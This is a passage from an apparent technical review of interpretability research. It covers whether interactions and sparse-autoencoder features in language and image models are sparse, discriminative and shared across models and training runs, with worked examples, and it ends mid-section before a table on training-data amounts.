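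In both studies, the models respond similarly when the same words are masked. Two models with the same score on all 1,024 masked versions of a prompt have the same AND effects, however different they are inside. Lou and colleagues describe shared interactions as evidence of similar "internal inference patterns", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### Two runs on one model

The number of shared interactions also depends on how stable the search is. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Lu Chen and colleagues ran the usual search for short lists of interactions twice on the same BERT model and input, with different starting values for the split between AND and OR. They kept the 100 strongest interactions of each type from each run, and the two sets overlapped by only 21%.

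Two sets of interactions can describe the same scores without having any interaction in common. Suppose "good" and "fun" each add 1 to a score, with no joint effect. We can describe this with two single-word interactions of +1 each, or with an AND interaction of +1 and an OR interaction of +1 between the two words. In the second description, if only one word is visible, only the OR applies and the score is 1. If both are visible, both interactions apply and the score is 2. The total effect size is 2 in either description, so minimising total size does not favour either.

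Lou and colleagues minimised the same total, so the overlap of up to 27.5% between different models should be compared with the overlap between two runs on one model, which may be far below 100%. The 21% for BERT isn't the right figure for this comparison, because the BERT lists had more than 80 interactions and included weaker ones, which are probably less stable. But if two runs on one model overlap by anywhere near 21% here, the models could be much more alike than their lists suggest. Repeating the search on one of the 16 models would measure that overlap, and it would take little computation because the 1,024 scores for each prompt already exist.

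### Searching for shared interactions on purpose

Chen and colleagues responded to this instability by changing the search. They fit several networks at the same time and minimise

$$\sum_{S} \max_i |I_i(S)| \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \sum_{S} |I_i(S)|$$

where $I_i(S)$ is the effect of set $S$ in network $i$, and both sums cover AND and OR interactions. The first term counts only the largest effect that any of the networks has for a given set. Once one network has an effect of 0.8 for "good, fun", another network can have an effect of up to 0.8 for the same set without increasing this term. The second term, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, stops the search from filling the lists with redundant interactions.

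This breaks ties sensibly. If two networks both add 1 for "good" and 1 for "fun", the first term is 2 when the search describes the networks the same way and 4 when it describes them differently, so the search will give them the same list.

But the search can also make different networks look more alike than they are. Suppose network A still adds 1 for each word, while network B adds 1 only when both words are visible. In the natural description, A has two single-word interactions and B has one AND interaction, so they share none and the first term is 3. Describing A with the AND and the OR instead lowers the first term to 2 and leaves the second term unchanged. The search will therefore select this description, in which both networks use the AND interaction "good, fun", even though A only adds the two words' separate effects.

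Chen and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of BERT that judged the sentiment of film reviews, on LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and on two image networks that recognised threes. For each pair, the joint search found more shared interactions than separate searches did, and the lists of interactions were only slightly less sparse. Interactions among few parts were again the most widely shared. The method therefore achieves its purpose, but the comparison can't show how much the networks already had in common, because the search rewards overlap.

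The joint search still has to reproduce each network's scores, which limits how much overlap it can create. Running the search with one network's scores shuffled would show how much overlap it creates.

### Finding interactions in long texts

The Shanghai method is practical for only about ten parts per prompt. Kang and colleagues at Berkeley designed SPEX for inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. It searches for Fourier terms, which are less sensitive to noise than AND effects.

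The formula for converting one into the other shows where the extra sensitivity comes from. If $F(T)$ is the Fourier term for set $T$, the AND effect of $S$ is

$$I(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T)$$

where the sum runs over $S$ and all larger sets that contain it. For a set of five parts the factor is 32, so an error of 0.01 in one Fourier term changes the AND effect by 0.32. The same formula would allow a direct comparison between the two groups' methods. Researchers could run SPEX on a ten-word prompt, convert its terms and check them against the AND effects calculated from all 1,024 scores.

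A text of 100 words has $2^{100}$ possible Fourier terms, so SPEX can't examine them one by one. It finds the large ones in the following steps:

1. It runs the network on 256 masked versions of the input, chosen so that the Fourier terms of these 256 scores are sums of the original terms. Each original term falls into exactly one of the 256 sums. If only a few terms are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
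2. To identify the set behind a large sum, it repeats the 256 runs after switching a chosen group of parts from visible to masked and from masked to visible. A term changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched parts. After several switches, the pattern of sign changes identifies the set.
3. It subtracts each term it has identified from the sums that contain it. This can leave another sum with only one large term, so the search continues until it finds nothing more.

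Switching the parts one at a time would take as many repeats as there are parts. Kang and colleagues choose the groups with an error-correcting code of a kind long used in digital communications. The code reduces the number of repeats to around 50 for a text of 900 words, and it can correct some of the wrong signs that smaller terms cause. They form the sums in three ways, so that two large terms that fall together in one are likely to be separate in another. For inputs of 467 to 973 parts, the whole procedure takes about 39,000 runs of the network.

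### How accurate the long-text explanations are

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In one, DistilBERT, a small language model, scored film reviews as positive or negative, and the parts were words. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the parts were the sentences of those articles. DROP questions require operations such as counting or addition, and the parts were words. For both question-answering tasks, the network score measured how readily the model gave its original answer when it read the masked text.

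They then used the terms they had found to predict the scores for 10,000 randomly masked versions of each input. They compared the results with those of additive methods, which give each part of the input a fixed contribution and ignore joint effects.

| Task | Parts per input | Average number of terms | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, best additive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
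| Film reviews | 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

For long inputs, this is a harder test than the one that produced the Shanghai group's $R^2$ of 0.997, because the test versions were almost certainly new to the method. A list of 118 terms predicts 87% of the variation for reviews of around 100 words, which is good evidence of sparsity from another group using different building blocks.

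The shortest reviews are less informative. A review of 8 to 11 words has only 256 to 2,048 masked versions, and the procedure calls for 16,128 runs, so the test contained few versions that SPEX hadn't seen. The lists were also not short, averaging 37% of all possible terms for reviews of 8 to 15 words, though many of those terms may have been tiny.

On the question-answering tasks, SPEX leaves much of the variation unexplained, up to about half on DROP. The network may have many small terms there, or SPEX may have missed some large ones. Kang and colleagues warn that their algorithm can fail when the scores aren't sparse. Because it searches for only a limited number of terms, it will return a fairly short list whether or not the scores are sparse. A short list is therefore evidence of sparsity only if the $R^2$ is also high. By that standard, the evidence for sparsity is strong for a small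 sentiment classifier and moderate for a small question-answering model.

Random test masks also give more weight to small sets. Each word is visible half of the time, so all the words in a five-word AND are visible together in only one version out of 32. Such an AND adds about an eighth as much variation to the test as a single word with an effect of the same size, so a method could miss most five-word phrases and still get a high $R^2$. In addition, almost every random version of a 1,000-word text hides between 450 and 550 words, so a good result on these versions doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the complete text.

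### Large terms and the smaller sets inside them

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for further structure that would reduce the number of runs. They found that when the Fourier term for a set of parts is large, the terms for its slightly smaller subsets are usually large too.

They measured this by taking the $k$ largest terms for an input. For each term, they removed one part at a time from its set and checked what fraction of the resulting sets were also among the $k$ largest. Suppose the four largest terms belong to the empty set, "never", "acting" and the pair "never, fails". Removing one word from the pair leaves either "never", which is among the four, or "fails", which isn't, so the pair scores 1/2. The other three score 1, and the average is 7/8. In real networks the average was above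 80% for every $k$ they tried. They measured it on 20 samples from the film reviews and an image-captioning task, using DistilBERT and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but not on a model that generates text.

The 80% average is easier to reach than it sounds. Removing the only part from a single-part set leaves the empty set, which is almost always on the list, so single parts almost always score 1. If 60% of the terms were single parts and the rest were pairs with only one member on the list, the average would be 80%. Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts a term only if every smaller set inside it is on the list. This measure stayed high but fell as $k$ grew.

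The pattern that Butler and colleagues found is what we would expect if scores consisted largely of ANDs and ORs. An AND among three words has equally large Fourier terms for every subset of those words, so it gets the highest possible value on this measure. An OR does too, but a lone parity function of the three words does not. The pattern would also appear if words mattered individually and in pairs, and it doesn't mean that a strong AND among several words must come with strong ANDs among fewer of them.

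Butler and colleagues use this structure in four steps:

1. They run the network on random masked versions of the input.
2. They fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each trained to correct the remaining errors of those before it. Every question in a tree asks whether a particular part is visible.
3. They calculate the Fourier terms of the trees exactly and keep the largest. About 200 are enough to match the accuracy of the full set.
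4. If it improves the fit, they estimate the sizes of these terms again from the original scores.

Trees suit the task because they build up sets one part at a time. A tree usually finds "never, fails" by first splitting on "never", which it does only if that word matters by itself. In simulations, trees were much more accurate than other standard methods when the large terms were accompanied by smaller terms made of some of the same parts. They did worse when the scores consisted of ten five-part terms without any smaller ones.

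ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and it was roughly 15 to 25% more accurate than an additive model. Butler and colleagues scaled the number of runs with the length of the input, and their settings give about 4,900 to 19,700 runs for a text of 300 words. SPEX was competitive with the additive model only at the upper end of these settings.

The paper also applies the method to attention heads, the components that move information between words. It measures the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on history questions when random groups of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers are switched off. Joint effects between heads, especially within a layer, mattered more in the last layers than in the first. Unlike interactions between words, these interactions are inside the network, but they don't show what any head responds to.

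### Testing whether interactions recur across texts

The Berkeley results support sparsity and the importance of small sets in language models. They provide much less evidence on whether models share interactions, because SPEX and ProxySPEX were built to explain one input at a time. Kang and colleagues compared two models on one puzzle, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both answered wrongly about nine times out of ten, but their important interactions differed. In GPT-4o mini, a strong negative interaction connected the two occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". In Llama, important negative interactions included "you haven't yet" and the pair "A, trolley". One puzzle is weak evidence about models in general, but it shows that two models can give the same answer while using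 different interactions.

Testing whether interactions transfer across inputs requires a different kind of experiment. Researchers could collect 100 film reviews that contain both "never" and "fails" and check how often the pair is salient. They would need to compare it with control pairs that appear equally often and equally close together. The control pairs should also have similar single-word effects, because a pair could be salient, for example, just because the two words matter individually and overlap as evidence.

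Researchers could use the same reviews to test discrimination power. If "never fails" raises the score for "positive" on 90 of the 100 reviews where it is salient, its effect is consistent. The test is harder for next-word prediction because the category changes from prompt to prompt. An interaction that raises the score for "variation" in one sentence has no obvious counterpart in a sentence that ends with "rules". Researchers would have to collect many prompts with the same next word, or switch to a fixed question such as whether a text is positive.

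Lou and colleagues count an interaction as shared only if it has the same sign in both models, so the agreement in sign is part of their definition and not a finding. The unshared interactions may include sets of words that are salient in both models but have opposite effects on their outputs. Counting these cases in the existing comparisons would help show whether words that are salient in both models usually have the same effect in each.

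## Features inside the network: are they few, and do they separate classes?

To study features instead of interactions, researchers have to record a network's internal activations and work out what each feature responds to. In image networks, they could start with single units.

### Matching units with labelled pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated a job that people had previously done by eye. They studied image networks in which each unit applies one small filter at every position in a picture. The result is a coarse grid of numbers, called an activation map, that shows where in the picture the unit responds. They compared these maps with a collection of pictures containing labelled regions for nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The comparison has four steps:

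1. Record the unit's activation map for every picture.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the region above that level.
4. Compare the marked regions with the regions labelled as a given concept, across all the pictures.

The unit's score for the concept is the overlap divided by the combined area:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both the marked and the labelled regions}}{\text{area in at least one of them}}$$

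Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if this score was above 0.04, and named it after its highest-scoring concept. If the marked and labelled regions each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. The threshold is low, but a much higher one would rule out common concepts. A unit's marked regions cover only about 0.5% of the total area, so for a concept that covers 5% of it the score can't be much above 0.1. The project's website shows example units for concepts such as "dog" and "airplane" with scores between 0.087 and 0.293. If the two regions are the same size, these scores mean that 16% to 45% of each region overlaps the other.

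People also checked the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They looked at 15 pictures per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the top layer, they agreed with an existing human description for 194 of the 256 units. For those 194, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and, in a second round, 91% of the human descriptions. So at least 138 units, or 54% of the layer, had an automatic label that people accepted. The same calculation gives 22% for the lowest layer, partly because the collection has few labels for the simple patterns those units detect.

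With 1,200 labels to choose from, some units will match one by luck. Bau and colleagues tested for this by rotating the top layer's activations, so that each of the 256 new units was a random mixture of all the old ones. Rotation loses no information, and the next layer could undo it. But the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so most of the original count depended on the particular units that training produced. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reached the same conclusion after comparing several architectures and kinds of training.

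### Why one unit responds to several things

A unit's best label can omit other things it responds to. Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and assigns it one concept, so a unit that responds strongly to dogs and more weakly to car wheels is labeled a dog detector. Units that respond to several unrelated things, called *polysemantic* units, are common, especially in language models.

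The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which says that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction instead of a unit of its own. Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features:

- Italy, with direction (1, 0)
- music, with direction (0, 1)
- grammar mistakes, with direction (0.6, 0.8)

Two units can represent three features, such as Italy, music and grammar mistakes. The first unit responds to Italy and grammar mistakes, and the second to music and grammar mistakes. Each unit therefore mixes two features, although each feature has its own direction in the space of the two units' activations. As long as the three features rarely occur together, later layers can separate them using the ratio between the two activations.

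Larger layers have room for many more features. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model that researchers often use for this work, has 2,304 numbers in its main activation vector. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so they are nearly perpendicular and hardly interfere with each other. The space can hold far more than 2,304 nearly perpendicular directions.

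### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions first. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of them, usually called a dictionary, from a large sample of a network's activations. The original network stays unchanged. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

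The first equation is the encoder. It gives each feature $j$ an activation $z_j$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second is the decoder, which adds up the features' directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each multiplied by its activation, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \; \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

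The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Many newer versions drop the second term and instead keep only the $k$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero.

Take the three directions above and the activation vector $x = (1.2, 1.7)$. Suppose the encoder multiplies $x$ by each direction, giving 1.2 for Italy, 1.7 for music and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.7 = 2.08 for grammar mistakes. If we keep only the largest, the reconstruction is 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (1.25, 1.66), which is nearly right. Italy and music together would reconstruct $x$ exactly, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss prefers the single feature:

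| Description of $x$ | Squared error | Activity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy 1.2, music 1.7 | 0 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| Grammar mistakes 2.08 | 0.004 | 0.208 | 0.212 |

The short list is therefore a result of the training objective. A researcher who sets $k$ to 32 will get at most 32 active features per token (a word or piece of a word), whatever the network does. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time on average, depending on the setting. At 160, about 0.2% of the features are active for any one token. But there are 32 times as many features as there are dimensions in the vector they describe, so only the number active at once is small.

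### How much of the activation survives

Researchers choose how many features are active, so that number alone is not evidence about the network. They can learn about the network by measuring how much of the activation those features reproduce and how well the network works when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used a separate ordinary autoencoder for each of four language models with about a billion parameters. The autoencoders explained 83% of the variance in the activations on average, from 81% for Llama-3.2 to 87% for Gemma-3. To measure the effect on next-token prediction, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. For comparison, they replaced the activations with their average, which removes all information about the particular text. The reconstructions avoided 96% of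 the increase in loss that using the average caused.

The 96% sounds better than it is because it is measured against a very bad model, the one with averaged activations. If the loss is 2.5 normally and 8.5 with averaged activations, a recovery of 96.3% gives a loss of about 2.7, which could be the difference between a good model and a noticeably weaker one. Ognev and colleagues also report that replacing activations at just one layer shifted the predicted probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.27. This means that if a next token is drawn from the intact model's predictions, the altered model gives it about 24% less probability on average (using the geometric mean).

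An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When every feature was equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

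This artificial space is more crowded than a real one. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference from the others typically shifts the reading of any one feature by an estimated 0.45 of its size, compared with about 0.26 for 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. Real features could be easier to find for this reason, though they also occur together in ways the artificial ones did not. Either way, explained variance is a poor measure of whether an autoencoder has found the network's own features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction was already good with little training data, while most individual features still changed from one autoencoder to another.

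### Describing the features of an untrained network

Researchers often support their claims about features with an automatic description test. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of it. Then a language model uses this description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. If it predicts well, the feature has a describable meaning, but this may not mean that the network has learned a concept.

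In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on both the random and the normal versions, with 32 active features per token, and tested 100 features from each autoencoder.

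In many settings, the random models' features got description scores close to those of the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models'. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector every time a token appeared, so a token such as "time" no longer had a consistent code. Description scores then fell almost to chance.

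That control suggests where the high scores come from. In a random network, the same token still enters with the same code every time, and random layers don't erase the differences between tokens. If an activation vector is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\Big(\sum_j a_j f_j\Big) = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j)$$

Multiplication changes the features' directions, but the same few features are active by the same amounts, and an autoencoder can find them again. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. In toy experiments with such steps, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can even make their inputs look sparser. A feature that is active only on the word "time" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about time.

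Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one or a few. This fits the idea that training builds more abstract features, but responding to many tokens isn't evidence of abstraction by itself, since features in the scrambled-code control consistently did so and had no describable meaning.

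The result also has limits. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores differed between trained and random one-layer models, and in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. Researchers therefore can't use description scores to establish whether a feature is learned unless they also report the score for a random version of the same network.

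Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's in another. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity with the random starting directions at 0.8 or above. The third version did nearly as well as a normal autoencoder, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%, with a description score of 0.88 compared with 0.90.

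They interpret this as evidence that standard tests can't show that features are meaningful, but a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction at that limit is 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction learned in training. Its similarity to a true feature can therefore be about 0.6, compared with 0.02 for a random direction. The fully fixed versions are better controls, and they were much worse at reconstruction, explaining 58% and 60%. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7.

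### Can a few features tell classes apart?

Studies of features often compare inputs in a category with inputs outside it, unlike Li and Zhang's test of discrimination power. In *sparse probing*, researchers take texts with a yes-or-no label, pick the few features whose average activation differs most between the two groups, and train a simple classifier on only those features.

Chanin (2026) audited such tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and measured an average accuracy of 76.3% with one feature and 80.0% with five, for an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. The averages cover 113 labelling tasks, from recognising Italian place names to spotting ungrammatical sentences. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 76.5% and 81.0% for another autoencoder on the same layer. Guessing would be right about half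 the time on balanced data, so one feature often carries a good deal of information about a class. Using four more features raises accuracy by only about four percentage points.

Picking the best of tens of thousands of features would give some accuracy even if none of them were meaningful. On a smaller set of tasks, the best single feature reached 65% in the autoencoder with a fixed random encoder and 70% in the fully trained one. Chance is 50%, so random directions were enough for 15 of the 20 points above chance. Korznikov and colleagues also report 70% for the version with fixed decoder directions, but that is a weaker control here because sparse probing uses only the encoder's output, and that version's encoder was trained.

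Averages hide large differences between tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which assembled the 113 tasks, scored classifiers by how often they rank a random positive example above a random negative one (the AUC, where 0.5 is chance). A single feature in Gemma-2-9B scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and another scored 0.989 at recognising places in Italy. When the researchers translated the living-room sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. This suggests the feature was closer to representing an English expression than a kind of room.

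Their study mainly compared classifiers that use these features with ordinary classifiers that use the whole activation vector. They tried logistic regression and four other standard methods on the raw activations, and logistic regression on 16 or 128 selected features. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set and tested it on new examples. They chose the feature-based method in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average result on the new examples. In head-to-head comparisons, it beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the datasets.

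Kantamneni and colleagues also tried conditions where a ready-made list of concepts should help most, such as very few training examples, rare classes and wrong labels. Features gave no consistent advantage there either. Another group had earlier reported a more favourable result after combining feature activations over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the features' win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers could also use the whole text.

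So the activations contain more information about these classes than a few features capture. Some of it may be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and some may be spread over hundreds of features. A classifier trained on labels also has an advantage because its training targets the distinction being tested, whereas the autoencoder learned its dictionary without those labels.

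Learning features without labels can also help. One feature that is active on ungrammatical text agreed only moderately with the labels in a standard grammar dataset (AUC 0.76), but many of the disagreements were caused by wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted the original label in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the single feature matched the vote considerably better than logistic regression did, probably because logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels. The researchers note that logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences.

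### From predicting a class to being used

A feature can predict a class for reasons unrelated to the class. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mostly on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Even a feature with the right meaning might be a by-product that no later layer uses. To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's activation and see how the output changes. Switching the feature off is called *ablation*, and adding more of it is called *steering*.

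RAVEL tests whether swapping feature activations from one text into another can change one fact while leaving others unchanged. For example, researchers encode the activation at "Paris" in the sentence "Paris is in France" into features. They replace some of these feature activations with those from "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones, and decode the result back into the network. If the swap works, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Researchers measure how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, then average the two rates.

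*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that swapping features in Gemma-2-2B scores 0.698 for changing the target attribute and 0.736 for preserving the others, an average of 0.717. The features must therefore carry information that later layers use, and the swaps can often separate a city's country from its language. But swapping every feature turns Paris into Tokyo, which nearly always changes the target and preserves almost nothing else, while swapping none has the opposite result. Both average near 0.5, so 0.717 is about 0.22 above what a swap can score without separating the attributes at all.

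Judged by improvement over 0.5, learned features matter more than Korznikov and colleagues suggest in their summary, which describes autoencoders with randomly fixed parts as competitive on RAVEL. Fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders averaged 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the version with fixed random directions and 0.63 for the one with a fixed encoder. Full training therefore made the improvement roughly twice as large or more. The gap is also far larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.009 in the natural-gradient study. The version with partly movable directions matched or beat the fully trained one, reaching 0.78, but it had also learned a good deal.

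RAVEL also measures something that reconstruction scores don't capture. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compared autoencoders that preserved next-token prediction about equally well. Those trained end to end, through the network's output, did notably worse on RAVEL.

Two other popular ablation tests are less reliable. In one, researchers switch off the features most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and check that classifiers for other classes still work. In the other, they switch off features to remove a misleading association from a biased classifier. Chanin found that when many features were switched off, scores on both tests got worse as the autoencoder trained, and he recommends dropping the tests. Both also measure damage to a classifier that researchers attached to the activations, so even a good score wouldn't show that the network itself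 uses the features.

For languages, the same features both separate classes and affect the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features across all the layers of Llama 3.2 1B for ones specific to one of 15 languages. A feature qualified if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in any other. Only 540 features qualified, about one in 4,000.

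Counting how many of each language's features were active identified the language of new texts about as well as fastText, a standard tool. When the researchers suppressed one language's features by subtracting their directions from the activations, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others. General damage to the network would have affected all the languages, so the selective effect is good evidence that the model uses these features. Adding the features instead could shift the model's output towards the chosen language. Each language had 36 features on average, and both interventions changed many features in several layers at once, so the evidence is for groups of features rather than for any single feature that stands for French or Thai.

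## Features inside the network: do they recur in other models?

If a language model has features for French text, other models may have them too. Researchers call a feature that recurs in this way *universal*, but they use the word for three different comparisons:

- between two autoencoders trained on the activations of one network
- between two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting values
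- between networks that differ in size, maker or training data

Comparing two autoencoders on the same network tests the extraction method. The result matters when comparing different networks, because if an autoencoder gives different features on every run, two identical networks will appear to differ.

### How researchers pair up features

Feature 500 in one autoencoder has no connection with feature 500 in another, so researchers have to pair the features before comparing them.

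For two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same network, researchers can compare the directions of their features. Two features usually count as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. Such a match almost never happens by chance. In the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, even the closest of 65,000 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. But matching features need not be identical, since a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them.

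Directions in two networks can't be compared directly, because each network has its own activation space. Researchers can instead give both networks the same texts and correlate the features' activations. They need a baseline for this, because the best match among thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by chance. They can also train a map from one network's activations to the other's and use it to translate the features, but some of the resulting agreement then comes from fitting the map.

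### Training the same autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

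They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in each one had no match in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features are much more reproducible than others.

Overlap fell when the autoencoder had more features or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than the newer TopK ones. Earlier studies used smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that more than 90% of features were shared.

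A feature can be meaningful and have a clear description, yet appear in only one run. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, however, and features found in more runs had better descriptions on average.

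### Features that reappear and features that don't

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. Features reappeared in about 75% of them on average, but few were close to that figure. Many reappeared in almost all of the autoencoders, and a smaller group in almost none.

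The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder all differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The pairing rule matters little, because both groups got nearly the same matches whether they paired features one-to-one or matched each feature to its closest counterpart.

They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

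| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which an average feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Automatic descriptions that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Automatic descriptions that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Effective number of dimensions, as a share of the whole space | 80–81% | 59–65% |

Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. They were also active less often, so the researchers switched off four of them for every stable feature. Even so, switching off the unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off the stable ones.

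When a feature doesn't reappear, the second autoencoder may have missed the information or divided it up differently. Suppose one run finds features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second run might find (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three dimensions. But the highest similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so the runs have no features in common at the usual threshold.

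Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features, which differ from one training run to the next, often lie in the same part of the space each time. They trained a classifier to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run, and it worked almost as well on other runs. In artificial data whose true features lay in a few dimensions, autoencoders found the right region but not the individual features.

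The regions they span also overlap between runs, but this is weaker evidence because the regions are so large. If a region covers 60% of the dimensions, a random direction has on average 60% of its squared length inside it, so the overlap is informative only if it is well above that level.

The group also pooled features from several runs and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, so researchers can get a more reproducible list of features without losing much accuracy. But in another test, similar training moved some features back towards less reproducible directions, so those directions may still help with reconstruction.

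### Changing the amount of data

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues tested how features change with the amount of training data. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

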